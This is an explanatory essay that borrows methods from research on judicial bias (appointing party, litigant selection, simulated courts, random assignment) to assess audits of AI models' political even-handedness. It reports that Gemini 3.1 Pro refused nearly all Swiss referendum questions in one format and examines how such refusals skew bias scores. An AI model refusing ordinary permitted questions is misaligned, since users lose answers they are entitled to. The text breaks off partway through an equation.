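# Using methods from the study of judicial bias to test whether AI models are politically even-handed

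## What partiality means for a judge and for an AI model

Since the 1940s political scientists, and later legal scholars, have used court records to study whether judges' politics affect their decisions. They have developed a range of methods for this and found that some of them mislead. A similar question now is whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, treat both sides of politics the same way when people consult them about taxes, abortion or an election. Some of the methods used to study judges can also be applied to models, but how well they work depends on what one means by partiality, and both fields have used words like it loosely.

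### How federal courts supply data

Most of the methods come from research on the United States federal courts, where the data are unusually tidy. The president nominates judges and the Senate confirms them, normally for life, so anyone can look up the party of the president who nominated a judge. Trial judges sit alone. Appeals usually go to a panel of three judges, who decide by majority, and each judge's vote is public, including dissents. The nine justices of the Supreme Court choose most of their own cases, taking a few dozen a year from several thousand petitions. Researchers can therefore count how each judge voted across thousands of disputes, but they cannot control which disputes reach those judges.

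To study the role of politics, a researcher must compare a judge's votes with some measure of the judge's views. Researchers usually use the party of the president who appointed the judge. *Measuring Political Preferences* (Epstein, Martin and Quinn, 2023) gives two reasons for this measure's popularity. Researchers can code it without making judgement calls, and it exists before the judge has cast any votes. The second reason matters because labelling a judge conservative based on her votes, and then using that label to explain the same votes, is circular.

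The appointing president's party is still only a rough proxy for a judge's politics. It assumes that all appointees are equally committed to the party's programme, but a former party official is probably more committed than a career lawyer. Presidents also don't always choose freely, because a custom called senatorial courtesy gives a senator from the president's party a large say over vacancies in the senator's own state. The standard measure for lower-court judges therefore uses the senator's ideology score where courtesy applied and the president's score otherwise.

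Epstein and colleagues also object that party and ideology are different. They cite a 2003 experiment by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, who showed people either a generous or a limited welfare proposal and told them that 95 per cent of either the Democrats or the Republicans in Congress backed it. The endorsement affected people's opinions more than the proposal's content did. In court records, the two influences are hard to separate. For example, John Schmidhauser found in 1961 that Whig justices had favoured the North in the sectional disputes of 1837–1860 and Democratic justices the South. He attributed this to party loyalty, while his contemporary Glendon Schubert took it as proof that the justices' attitudes had influenced their decisions.

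### What an AI audit consists of

An audit of a model has fewer parts than a court. The auditor writes prompts (the requests put to the model), collects the answers, notes the refusals, and gives everything to a grader (a person or another AI model) that scores each answer. The scores go into a summary figure.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is a typical case. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On the border, the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". OpenAI's own GPT-5 thinking model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, offering political opinions as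 the model's own, covering one side of a contested matter more fully, and refusing without good reason. It then scored each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). Other auditors have used different scales. For CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy had two AI graders from rival companies score each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

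A judge must generally rule on a case that is properly before her, but a model can refuse a request. A model that refuses conservatives' requests and fulfils liberals' is partial even if every answer it gives is faultless. An audit that excludes refusals can therefore miss this partiality.

Developers want such audits because people of all political views use their products. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) warns that a model that argues better for one side fails to respect its users' independence. Governments want the audits because they now buy these models in quantity, and the US government has made political neutrality a condition of purchase.

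The American rules are still changing. An executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set out truth-seeking and ideological neutrality as two "Unbiased AI Principles". In December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), turned the order into instructions for agencies. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing policies, and the instructions lapse after two years unless OMB renews them. Agencies that want more than the minimum paperwork may ask a vendor for the results of its own bias tests. OMB gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test but sets no pass mark.

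The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since softened the language in its new contract clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. The agency kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from the agency's own regulations, and a formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A day later, by contrast, the Pentagon issued a memo that calls compliance with the original directives mandatory and supplies template contract language for enforcing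 them, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, asked in July for comments on a proposed policy statement, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026).

The order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments. An audit of a model's answers cannot show what the developers intended, and "neutral" could refer to any of several measurable things.

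### Lean, partiality and disagreement

Lean is the average political direction of a judge's votes or a model's answers, regardless of who is asking or benefiting. Partiality is treating a claim or request differently because of the party or ideology associated with it. Even-handedness, its opposite, is treating equivalent requests equivalently. Disagreement is how often two decision-makers reach different decisions on the same matter. People often confuse these concepts, and a made-up example shows why they should not.

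Suppose election officials strike 20 Democrats and 20 Republicans off the ballot over faulty signatures, and all 40 candidates ask a court to restore them. The two groups have equally good cases. Researchers code a vote to restore a candidate as liberal because it widens access to the ballot. Two judges each decide all 40 cases.

| | Democrats restored | Republicans restored | Liberal votes | Gap between parties |
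|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Adams | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 80% | none |
| Judge Baker | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 50% | 40 points, favouring Republicans |

Adams leans well to the left but treats the parties alike. Baker is a perfect centrist on the usual scale but treats Democrats worse than Republicans. The two must disagree in at least 12 of the 40 cases, but an outsider couldn't tell from that figure which of them favours a party. Disagreement need not involve politics. If two judges each restored half the Democrats and half the Republicans, but never the same individuals, they would disagree in every case without either leaning or favouring a party.

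Published work on models measures all of these, sometimes under the same name. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) measures lean. Before Sweden's 2026 election, the researchers had six models carry out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. They classified the roughly 148,000 resulting texts as positive, negative or neutral towards each proposal, then compared the pattern with the positions of the Swedish parties. Most models landed near the middle, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated markedly on migration, crime and gender. A model in the middle could still be a Baker, writing a stronger opinion piece for one party than for its rival.

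Anthropic scores something closer to partiality by comparing a model's answers to two requests that favor opposite sides of the same topic. The company's aims for Claude cover both partiality and lean, and a model could meet either aim while failing the other. Anthropic wants Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality, which concerns partiality. It has also trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, which concerns lean.

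### Relative and absolute partiality

The ballot example contains a convenience that real courts rarely offer, the assumption that both parties' cases were equally good. Without it, Baker's 40-point gap is ambiguous. Write g for the gap an observer sees in a judge's decisions, counted as positive when it favours Republicans. Write m for the gap that a perfectly impartial judge would show because one party's cases happened to be stronger, and b for the judge's own partiality. If the effects simply add up, then

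g = m + b.

The observer knows g and wants to find b, but seldom knows m. The standard solution is to compare two judges who face the same mix of cases. Because m is the same for both, subtracting one judge's gap from the other's leaves the difference between their partialities. For Baker and Adams, that difference is 40 points.

This is relative partiality, a difference between two decision-makers in how they treat the two sides. The difference is real, but it does not show which judge, if either, is neutral. If the parties' cases were equally strong, Adams is impartial and Baker favours Republicans by 40 points. If the Republicans' cases deserved to succeed 40 points more often, Baker is impartial and Adams favours Democrats by 40. If they deserved to succeed 20 points more often, Adams favours Democrats by 20 and Baker favours Republicans by 20. The votes are equally consistent with all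 three possibilities. Comparisons between Democratic and Republican appointees have the same limit, because no judge in either group is known to be neutral.

Absolute partiality is one decision-maker's departure from a stated standard of equal treatment. Measuring it requires either supplying m or constructing cases in which m is zero. Researchers who study real courts can seldom do this. AI auditors can at least try, because they write the requests themselves. They usually have to try, because buyers and developers want to know whether a particular model is partial. Showing that it is less partial than a competitor's model does not answer that question, since the competitor's model may be very partial.

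### Whether ideology in judging is bias at all

Even if everyone accepts that Adams leans left, it doesn't follow that she has done anything wrong. Lawyers and political scientists have argued about this point for decades. The political scientists Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth hold that Supreme Court justices decide according to their political attitudes. In their view, William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was very conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was very liberal. Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge in Washington, complained that such scholars depict judges as "knee-jerk ideologues" who ignore the law.

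Fischman and Law (2009), in *What Is Judicial Ideology, and How Should We Measure It?*, think the quarrel wrongly assumes that a decision is either legal or ideological. Their plainest counterexample is discretion. The law often requires a judge to use her own judgement within limits, without specifying how. A judge who always uses that freedom in a conservative direction is behaving ideologically while obeying the law.

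Their other example is Justice Antonin Scalia's originalism, the practice of reading a legal text by its original meaning. Most observers would call it a respectable judicial philosophy, but Scalia might have favoured it partly because it tends to give conservative results. Even if he did not, a person can be both principled and an ideologue, and a view about the proper role of judges in a democracy is arguably a political view. Judges also disagree about how much discretion they have, and that disagreement can be ideological, so there is no neutral way to say where discretion ends. Fischman and Law think the right definition of "ideology" depends on the researcher's purpose.

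Among the things people call "ideological", they list pursuing a policy outcome separately from favouring or disfavouring certain types of litigant, a distinction that is especially useful for an audit. Legitimate disagreement is a good defence against the charge of pursuing outcomes, since Adams can say that she reads election law generously and give her reasons. Baker would need a theory on which the signature rules mean one thing for Republicans and another for Democrats. The law does distinguish between some kinds of litigant (prosecutors carry a burden of proof that defendants do not), but it doesn't allow a judge to distinguish by party membership. A party gap that remains after allowing for merit is therefore strong evidence of bias in a judge, while lean is only weak evidence.

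This defence applies less well to models. Presidents choose judges partly for their outlook, and senators vote on them knowing this, but nobody has given a chatbot discretion over public questions in that way. A person can reasonably object to a political lean in a model that they would tolerate in a judge, but that objection is separate from the claim that the model treats people unequally.

### Whether a model could be neutral at all

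*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument about AI but goes further, claiming that full neutrality is unattainable. It defines political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others. It argues that this ideal itself endorses particular values, such as tolerance, that the middle of the spectrum is a position like any other, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. It also argues that nobody could verify neutrality, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Finally, it describes technical obstacles. Training data and human feedback are themselves slanted, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased on a given occasion because its output varies by chance.

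Their conclusion is milder than their title. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", they propose eight ways of approximating it. Four apply to a single answer: refusing, giving a related but evasive reply, presenting all reasonable views, or labelling the answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system. "Uniform neutrality" means the model responds in about the same way whatever information it has about the user, "reflective neutrality" means each user gets a model that shares their own bias, and "system transparency" means disclosing the system's bias. The eighth applies to all the models in use together and requires only that they differ enough from one another.

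A single audit cannot use all of these standards. A chatbot that tells each user what the user already believes is perfectly reflective but fails uniform neutrality completely. A market of flagrantly partial models could pass the diversity test, which rewards disagreement between decision-makers and does not require any of them to be even-handed. Some researchers instead define an answer as neutral if readers on both sides approve of it equally.

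The impossibility argument is strongest against claims about a model's political lean. If there is no neutral point, a score of zero only reflects where the scale puts its centre. The argument has less force against a test of partiality, which compares how a model handles two requests and needs neither a true centre nor access to anyone's intentions. It still raises two problems for such a test. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of the available information may differ between political viewpoints, so equally good answers to both sides could require the model to rely on weaker evidence for one of them. Someone also has to decide how alike the two answers must be. Anthropic points out that models would rarely pass if both answers had to place a word like "although" in the same spot, while a test of length alone would miss one answer being much more persuasive than the other. Even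 the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its own standard of objectivity did not score zero for bias under its rubric.

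## Which cases enter the sample

In the ballot example, all 40 candidates went to court whatever their chances, but real litigants consider their chances first. A Democrat with a doubtful case who knew Judge Baker's habits might not sue, and election officials who expected to lose might put a Republican back on the ballot without a hearing. Baker would then see mostly the Democrats' stronger cases and the Republicans' weaker ones, and the 40-point gap would shrink even though Baker had not changed.

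Case selection determines which disputes or prompts reach the decision-maker and the dataset. Litigants do much of the selecting in most courts, whereas the auditor usually chooses the prompts in an AI audit. This removes some problems and introduces others.

### Why tried cases tend to be close

Priest and Klein (1984) gave the standard account of selection by litigants in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They imagine all disputes of one kind, such as negligence claims, lined up by how badly the defendant behaved. The decision standard is the point on the line at which the court starts finding for the plaintiff. Both sides know the standard, but each can only estimate, with random error, where their own case falls.

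Whether they settle depends on how far apart their estimates are. Write p for the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and d for the defendant's estimate of the same chance. The damages are J, the two sides' combined cost of a trial is C, and their combined cost of settling is S. The plaintiff will accept any settlement that beats the expected result of a trial, and the defendant will pay anything up to a trial's expected cost. No sum satisfies both of them, and the case goes to trial, when

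p − d > (C − S) / J.

If $100,000 is at stake, and the two sides would together spend $30,000 on a trial or $10,000 on a settlement, the right-hand side is 0.2. They go to trial only if the plaintiff rates her chances of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

Disagreements that large are common near the decision standard and rare far from it. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) illustrates this with two cases. In both, the plaintiff's reading of the facts is more favourable to her than the defendant's reading is, by one standard deviation of either side's error. In the first case, the plaintiff thinks the facts fall exactly on the standard, so she puts her chance of winning at 50 per cent, while the defendant puts it at 16 per cent. Their estimates are 34 percentage points apart, so they go to trial. In the second, the plaintiff thinks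 the facts fall two standard deviations short of the standard. She puts her chance at about 2 per cent and the defendant puts it at 0.1 per cent, which is close enough for them to settle.

As both sides get better at predicting the outcome, only cases very near the standard still go to trial. About as many of these fall just above it as just below, so plaintiffs win about half, whatever share they would have won if every dispute had gone to trial.

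A biased judge doesn't change the win rate either. Suppose a judge demands more from Democratic plaintiffs than from Republican ones, and the local lawyers know it. Democrats whose cases would be close before a fair judge expect to lose, so they settle for very little. The Democrats who do go to trial have cases strong enough to be close under the harsher standard, and they win about half of them. Republicans go to trial with weaker cases and also win about half. The observed gap g is about zero because the difference in merit m cancels the judge's partiality b. The trial record does not show the money Democrats lose through smaller settlements.

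This result requires conditions that often don't hold in real courts. Both sides must have the same amount at stake. A doctor accused of malpractice, for example, also risks their reputation, and when defendants have more to lose, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half of trials. The 50 per cent figure is also a limit, which the win rate approaches as the parties' errors shrink towards zero and trials disappear. Priest and Klein supported it with simulations and graphs, and *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proved it rigorously three decades later. The paper also examined the looser claim that selection always moves the win rate closer to 50 per cent than it would be if nobody settled, and found that this is only sometimes true when the parties predict less accurately.

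### What win rates can still reveal

Priest and Klein concluded from their model that, if selection is this strong, researchers can learn nothing about the law or the judges who apply it from the share of trials that plaintiffs win. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reply that selection is only partial. They argue that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, a large enough change in the law in plaintiffs' favour still raises plaintiffs' win rate enough for a researcher to detect in a sample of reasonable size.

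The dispute is partly about how many cases settle. Priest and Klein saw that about 1 per cent of American cases reached trial and inferred that the other 99 per cent settled, which would mean that litigants predict verdicts very well. But judges also end many cases by ruling on motions, without a trial. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in other countries it is often 20 per cent or lower. Real courts are therefore far from the limit at which almost every case settles.

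The evidence mostly supports them. Joel Waldfogel found that plaintiffs won nearly half of trials where only around 10 per cent of cases were tried, but that win rates strayed far from half where trials were common. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue studied job discrimination suits, reasoning that workers bring weaker cases in recessions because other jobs are harder to find. Win rates fell in recessions, whereas they should have stayed constant if they carried no information.

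Selection doesn't always favour close cases, either. A doctor often knows better than the patient whether something went wrong, and a doctor at fault has good reason to accept a settlement that a blameless one would refuse. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review both settled and tried malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10 per cent went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. Someone who looked only at the trials would conclude that patients' claims were weaker than they are.

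Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, thinks that Klerman and Lee are too optimistic, because a win rate can even move in the wrong direction. Here is one of his examples with made-up numbers. Defendants come in three equally common types, with a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of losing at trial. Defendants know their own chances, but plaintiffs can't tell the types apart. The stakes are $100 and a trial costs each side $10. A plaintiff does best by demanding $90 to settle, which only the 80 per cent defendants will pay. The other two types go to trial, where plaintiffs win 35 per cent of the time. Now the law changes in plaintiffs' favour, and three-quarters of the 20 per cent cases become 50 per cent cases. Plaintiffs do better by lowering their demand to $60, which the 50 per cent defendants will pay too. Only the remaining 20 per cent cases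 now go to trial, so the plaintiffs' win rate falls to 20 per cent.

Klerman and Lee's assumptions exclude this possibility, but Gelbach objects that it is hard to check whether real disputes satisfy those assumptions. His objection seems right insofar as a change in a win rate is hard to interpret without separate evidence about how the mix of cases changed. A win rate of 50 per cent is even weaker evidence, because a fair court and a biased one can both produce it.

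### A simulated Supreme Court

Supreme Court justices also affect which cases enter the sample, because they choose the cases they hear. Over the twentieth century the Court reversed the lower court in around 60 per cent of its cases, while federal appeals courts did so in roughly 30 per cent of their published decisions. The difference may arise because the justices pick cases in order to reverse the lower court. A less likely explanation is that they are more inclined to reverse than appeals judges are.

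Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, examined how badly this could mislead researchers. Because a real court's true preferences are unknown, they simulated a court and set its preferences themselves. They took a random sample of published appeals decisions on police searches from 1960 to 1990 and copied it ten times to make a pool of 12,610 cases. They then assigned a weight to each relevant fact, such as whether the police had searched a home or had a warrant, and treated these weights as the court's true preferences. Almost all the weights came from a statistical analysis of real Supreme Court decisions. The sum of the weights that applied to a case determined its probability of a conservative outcome (the court upholds the search), and a random draw then decided the outcome.

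Next, Kastellec and Lax simulated a researcher who sees only the cases the court takes. In each run they drew 300 cases, choosing about 120 by a selection rule and the other 180 at random. One rule picked close cases, where the probability of a conservative outcome was between 45 and 55 per cent. Another picked anomalies, where the outcome was the opposite of what the facts strongly suggested. They estimated the weights from those 300 cases, compared the estimates with the true weights, and repeated this 1,000 times for each rule.

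Estimates from the whole pool detected each true effect in nearly every run. Random samples of 300 reliably detected five of the nine effects that the study reports, and often missed the other four because the samples were small. Selection made the estimates much less reliable. The extent of the search affected the outcome, but under most selection rules the estimates detected this in no more than 38 per cent of runs, and under several they almost never did. Searching a home lowered the chance of a conservative outcome by about 40 percentage points, but the typical estimate ranged from a fall of 49 points to a rise of 3.5, depending on the rule. The rules that produced the most misleading estimates also tended to produce the smallest margins of error.

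Case selection also distorted the simulated court's apparent lean. About 25 per cent of outcomes in the pool were liberal, but when the rule picked close cases regardless of their outcome, the typical sample overstated that share by 11 points. About half of the 120 close cases and a quarter of the 180 random ones came out liberal, which makes roughly 105 out of 300, or 35 per cent. The conservative court looked more moderate only because it heard hard cases. If the mix of cases changes over time, the ideology scores that researchers calculate for justices may change for the same reason.

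Kastellec and Lax then used the estimated weights to predict how the court would decide the cases it had not taken. Predictions based on a random sample were wrong 19 per cent of the time, and those based on close cases did about as well. The error rate rose to about 30 per cent with anomalies, and to 53 per cent with anomalies that all had liberal outcomes. Always guessing "conservative" would have been wrong in only 25 per cent of cases. An audit that uses a few hundred unusual prompts to judge how a model handles everything else risks the same kind of error.

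The simulation does not show how large the distortion is in real research, because nobody knows exactly how the justices choose cases. But the rules it used were plausible, and the 180 random cases in each sample diluted their effect.

### How the choice of requests changes a refusal rate

Selection can hide or exaggerate an AI model's partiality. Suppose every political request has a risk score between 0 and 1, with scores spread evenly over that range for both sides. Assume also that a given score means the same risk on either side and that neither side's requests have more merit. A hypothetical model refuses left-coded requests, those that serve the political left, if they score above 0.6, and right-coded ones if they score above 0.4. This model is partial because it refuses a right-coded request that scores 0.5 but answers the left-coded equivalent. Its refusal rates depend on which requests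 someone counts.

| Requests in the sample | Left-coded refused | Right-coded refused |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 40% | 60% |
| Only requests within 0.1 of that side's own threshold | 50% | 50% |
| Equal numbers from the two groups above | 45% | 55% |
| All requests except those more than 0.1 above that side's threshold | 14% | 20% |
| Only requests scoring 0.4 to 0.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Only requests scoring below 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

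The second row shows what Priest and Klein would predict. Left-wing users send requests that score from 0.5 to 0.7, right-wing users send requests that score from 0.3 to 0.5, and the 20-point gap disappears. The third row matches Klerman and Lee's reply, since partial selection only halves the gap.

The analogy with lawsuits is imperfect. Defendants pay to settle claims that are certain to succeed, which keeps those claims out of trials. Nobody pays a chatbot's users to withhold harmless requests, so users keep making them. If users learn anything from refusals, they are more likely to drop or reword requests they expect the model to refuse. Kastellec and Lax mention that litigants may similarly change which cases they appeal in response to a key ruling.

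In the fourth row, users drop only the requests that are well above their side's threshold, and the gap falls to 6 points. This is a problem for anyone who measures partiality from records of real conversations. If refusals of right-coded requests fell over a year, the developer might have relaxed the threshold, or right-wing users might have stopped asking.

An auditor who writes the prompts doesn't depend on what users choose to send, and can give both sides requests of equal risk. The last two rows show that the choice of requests still matters, because the model's partiality produces a 100-point gap on requests in the middle of the range and no gap on safe ones. The middle of the range covers only a fifth of the requests that people might make, so reporting the 100-point gap as the model's general behaviour would exaggerate the partiality. It is therefore better to report results at each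 level of risk than one average.

### Which topics the auditor chooses

OpenAI took the 100 topics for its 2025 evaluation from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural disputes, such as gender roles and parenting. It left out answers that rely on web search. Each topic had five prompts, two of them emotionally charged, regardless of how often people ask about it. Hard cases make up a much larger share of the set than of everyday use, just as they make up a larger share of the Supreme Court's docket than of ordinary litigation.

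OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, which the company says resemble typical use, but moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal prompts pulled the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores, out of 1, of 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Overall, the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Any overall score depends on OpenAI's mixture of prompts. It overstates the bias a typical user would meet and understates it for someone who asks only charged questions. The comparison between old and new models is more reliable, because all the models answered the same prompts.

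The choice of questions can even change the direction in which a model seems to lean. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two sets of Swiss political questions. The first was Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that helps voters compare candidates. Barmettler gave it to 72 models, kept 66 for analysis, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, one of the two houses of parliament. The second set was 48 proposals on which the country held referendums between March 2021 and March 2026. Nine leading models received a summary from the official voters' booklet and had to answer Yes or No. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused, which left eight models.

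The eight models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing parties on the questionnaire, but on the referendums they agreed most with centrist parties. They were closer to the Social Democrats than to the centrist party Die Mitte by 4 points on the questionnaire, and closer to Die Mitte by 22 points on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its referendum votes.

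The study tested only eight models. The pattern of agreement shifted in the same direction in all eight, so the main statistical test gave a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible with that many models. This is good evidence that these models shifted, but much weaker evidence about the size of the shift in others. Part of the drop in agreement with the left comes from replacing a four-point answer scale with a choice between Yes and No.

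Two of the models voted No on almost all of the 48 proposals. Grok voted Yes on 3 and Mistral on 8. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 per cent. Barmettler describes this as an aversion to change rather than a left-right bias, but the mix of proposals can make it look like one. Of the 40 proposals with a clear direction, 23 were progressive and 17 conservative, so a model that always voted No would take the conservative side 23 times out of 40. If 23 had been conservative and 17 progressive, the same model would have appeared to lean left.

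Barmettler suggests that a model that rejects more proposals once it is given the practical trade-offs will move away from left-wing parties, because those parties more often recommend change. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral but can't easily explain the other six models, whose share of Yes votes did not differ significantly from half.

The models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 agreed with the voters on 47 of the 48 proposals. Barmettler found no significant drop in this agreement on referendums held after a model's release, but for some models the check used as few as eight of them. Barmettler also argues that remembering the results would not determine which party a model sides with. But it could if centrist parties were more often on the winning side.

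One clear advantage of the referendums is that Barmettler did not choose the topics. The study began with 50 national votes from a five-year period and left out two whose format did not allow a simple Yes or No. Kastellec and Lax recommend something similar for courts, citing a study that examined all the statutes the Supreme Court might have struck down instead of only those it reviewed. Auditors in other countries could use every bill that reached a vote in one session of a legislature. Such a list would still reflect the priorities of whoever controlled the agenda, but the auditor could not have picked the bills to make a model look good or bad.

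### Refusals as missing data

The way an auditor counts refusals can determine the result. Barmettler asked the referendum questions in all four of Switzerland's national languages. Mistral voted Yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German and on 82 per cent in Romansh, which only about 60,000 people regularly speak. However, it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions, so the 82 per cent is based on about 28 answers. Mistral's Yes rate in Romansh falls to about 48 per cent if refusals count as No and rises to about 90 per cent if they count as Yes. An auditor can report these two figures as the lower and upper limits of what the Yes rate could have been if the model had answered every question.

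Treating a refusal as a neutral answer is no safer, because it makes a model that often refuses look more moderate than its other answers suggest. Barmettler did this on the questionnaire, scoring each missing answer at the midpoint of the scale, but limited this effect by excluding models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and checking that the models as a group still stood left of the parliamentary average with other values for the missing answers.

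If an audit excludes models that refuse to answer, its results describe only the models that answered. Refusal rates also depend on the format of the prompt. Gemini refused 98 per cent of the referendum questions when given the short German summary, but only 13 per cent when given the full German text. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when given longer texts in German or French. An auditor who tried only one format could easily mistake the effect of that format for a fixed policy of the model.

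Dropping refusals can even make a model appear to favour the side it treats worse. Suppose the made-up model with thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 hedges more as the risk rises, so that the quality of an answer is 1 minus the request's risk score. The left-coded requests it answers have risk scores from 0 to 0.6, and its answers to them have an average quality of 0.7. The right-coded requests it answers have scores from 0 to 0.4, and the average quality is 0.8. Judged on its answers alone, the model appears to favour the right. If each refusal counts as zero quality, the averages become 0.42 for the left and 0.32 for the right, and the model appears to favour the left.

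When the model answers requests of equal risk from both sides, its answers are equally good. It is partial only in what it refuses, and neither pair of averages shows this. An audit can show it by reporting each side's refusal rate and then comparing quality only on topics where the model answered both sides. OpenAI's evaluation keeps refusals in the data, and few lacked a valid reason, but that result depends on which reasons the grader judged valid.

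### What the rate is a share of

OpenAI also applied its evaluation method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of all responses showed any sign of political bias. This rate is not directly comparable with the scores on its test prompts, because the denominator includes every response ChatGPT gives, including recipes, computer code and help with homework. OpenAI attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted queries.

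If only political responses can show political bias, the overall rate is

overall rate = share of responses that are political × rate of bias among political responses.

OpenAI published only the first of these three quantities. If one response in a hundred is political, its estimate means that fewer than 1 per cent of political responses showed bias. If one in a thousand is political, that rate could be almost 10 per cent, and if only one in ten thousand is, nearly all political responses could have shown bias.

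The choice of denominator also affects trends. If people doubled their use of ChatGPT for everything except politics, the overall rate would roughly halve without any change in how the model handles political questions. Court statistics have the same weakness. The legal scholars Lahav and Siegelman attribute perhaps 60 per cent of a ten-year fall in plaintiffs' win rates in federal courts to a shift in filings towards the kinds of lawsuit that plaintiffs seldom win.

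An overall rate still gives a rough idea of how often users encounter biased answers, and even a tiny rate can mean many of them, since 0.01 per cent of a billion responses is 100,000. But it does not show whether those answers favour one side. To judge even-handedness, a buyer would need the rate among political responses, with separate figures for requests from the left and from the right.

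## Random assignment of judges, panels and models

In the ballot example, Adams and Baker decided the same 40 cases, but a real trial case normally goes to only one judge. If lawyers could steer strong Republican cases to Baker and weak ones to Adams, any difference between the judges' records would mostly reflect the lawyers' choices. Many courts prevent this by assigning judges at random, both to share out the work and to stop litigants from choosing a sympathetic judge. Random assignment also gives researchers something close to an experiment.

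### What a lottery makes comparable

When a court assigns cases at random, the assignment does not depend on the evidence, the lawyers or anyone's politics, so over many cases each judge receives about the same proportion of strong and weak claims. The judges' caseloads are also similar in features that no dataset records, such as how credible a witness seemed, whereas statistical adjustment can account only for measured features. A speaker at a Brookings event (2012) called random assignment an "exceptionally fortunate procedure" because it separates the influence of judges' characteristics from the types of cases they get.

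Random assignment makes judges comparable only within one court and period, since judges in Vermont and Texas receive cases from different pools. It also doesn't make the two political sides' cases comparable. If Republicans bring stronger cases than Democrats, every judge in the court faces the same imbalance.

The subtraction that compared Adams with Baker relies on this shared imbalance, and statisticians call it difference-in-differences. Suppose a chat service sends each request at random to one of two models. Model A grants 70 of 100 left-coded requests and 50 of 100 right-coded ones, and model B grants 60 of each. Write L and R for the percentages of left-coded and right-coded requests that a model grants. As before, m is the gap due to merit and b is the decision-maker's own partiality. Then

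(R_A − L_A) − (R_B − L_B) = (m + b_A) − (m + b_B) = b_A − b_B.

Filling in the numbers gives (50 − 70) − (60 − 60) = −20, so model A treats left-coded requests 20 points more favourably, relative to right-coded ones, than model B does.

As with Adams and Baker, this figure doesn't show which model is neutral. B grants 60 requests from each side, but that makes it neutral only if the two sides' requests deserved equal success, and random assignment can't establish that.

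The subtraction also assumes that merit adds the same number of points to every decision-maker's gap. This assumption can fail when one decision-maker is stricter than another. Suppose merit scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1 for left-coded requests and from 0 to 0.8 for right-coded ones. A strict model that grants everything above 0.5 grants 62.5 per cent of left-coded requests and 37.5 per cent of right-coded ones. A lenient model that grants everything above 0.1 grants 100 and 87.5 per cent. Their gaps are 25 and 12.5 points, so subtracting one from the other suggests a difference in partiality even though each model applies the same standard to both sides. Strictness alone can't explain the difference between A and B, because each grants 120 of its 200 requests, but in real data a researcher has to check whether the models are equally strict.

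### Sentencing by Republican and Democratic appointees

*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang 2019) applies this design to federal criminal sentences, with the defendant's race in place of the politics of a request. The public sentencing records omit judges' names, so Cohen and Yang matched these records to a second set that included them. They could match about half of the cases from 1999 to 2015, covering 546,916 defendants and 1,398 judges.

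They first checked the lottery. Black defendants made up 29.8 per cent of Republican appointees' cases and 28.7 per cent of Democratic appointees'. Once they compared cases within the same court and year, defendants' characteristics together did not predict which kind of judge a defendant would get (p = 0.43 with no other adjustment reported for that test). They then estimated an equation which, stripped of its other terms, is

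sentence = r × Republican + k × black + d × (Republican × black).

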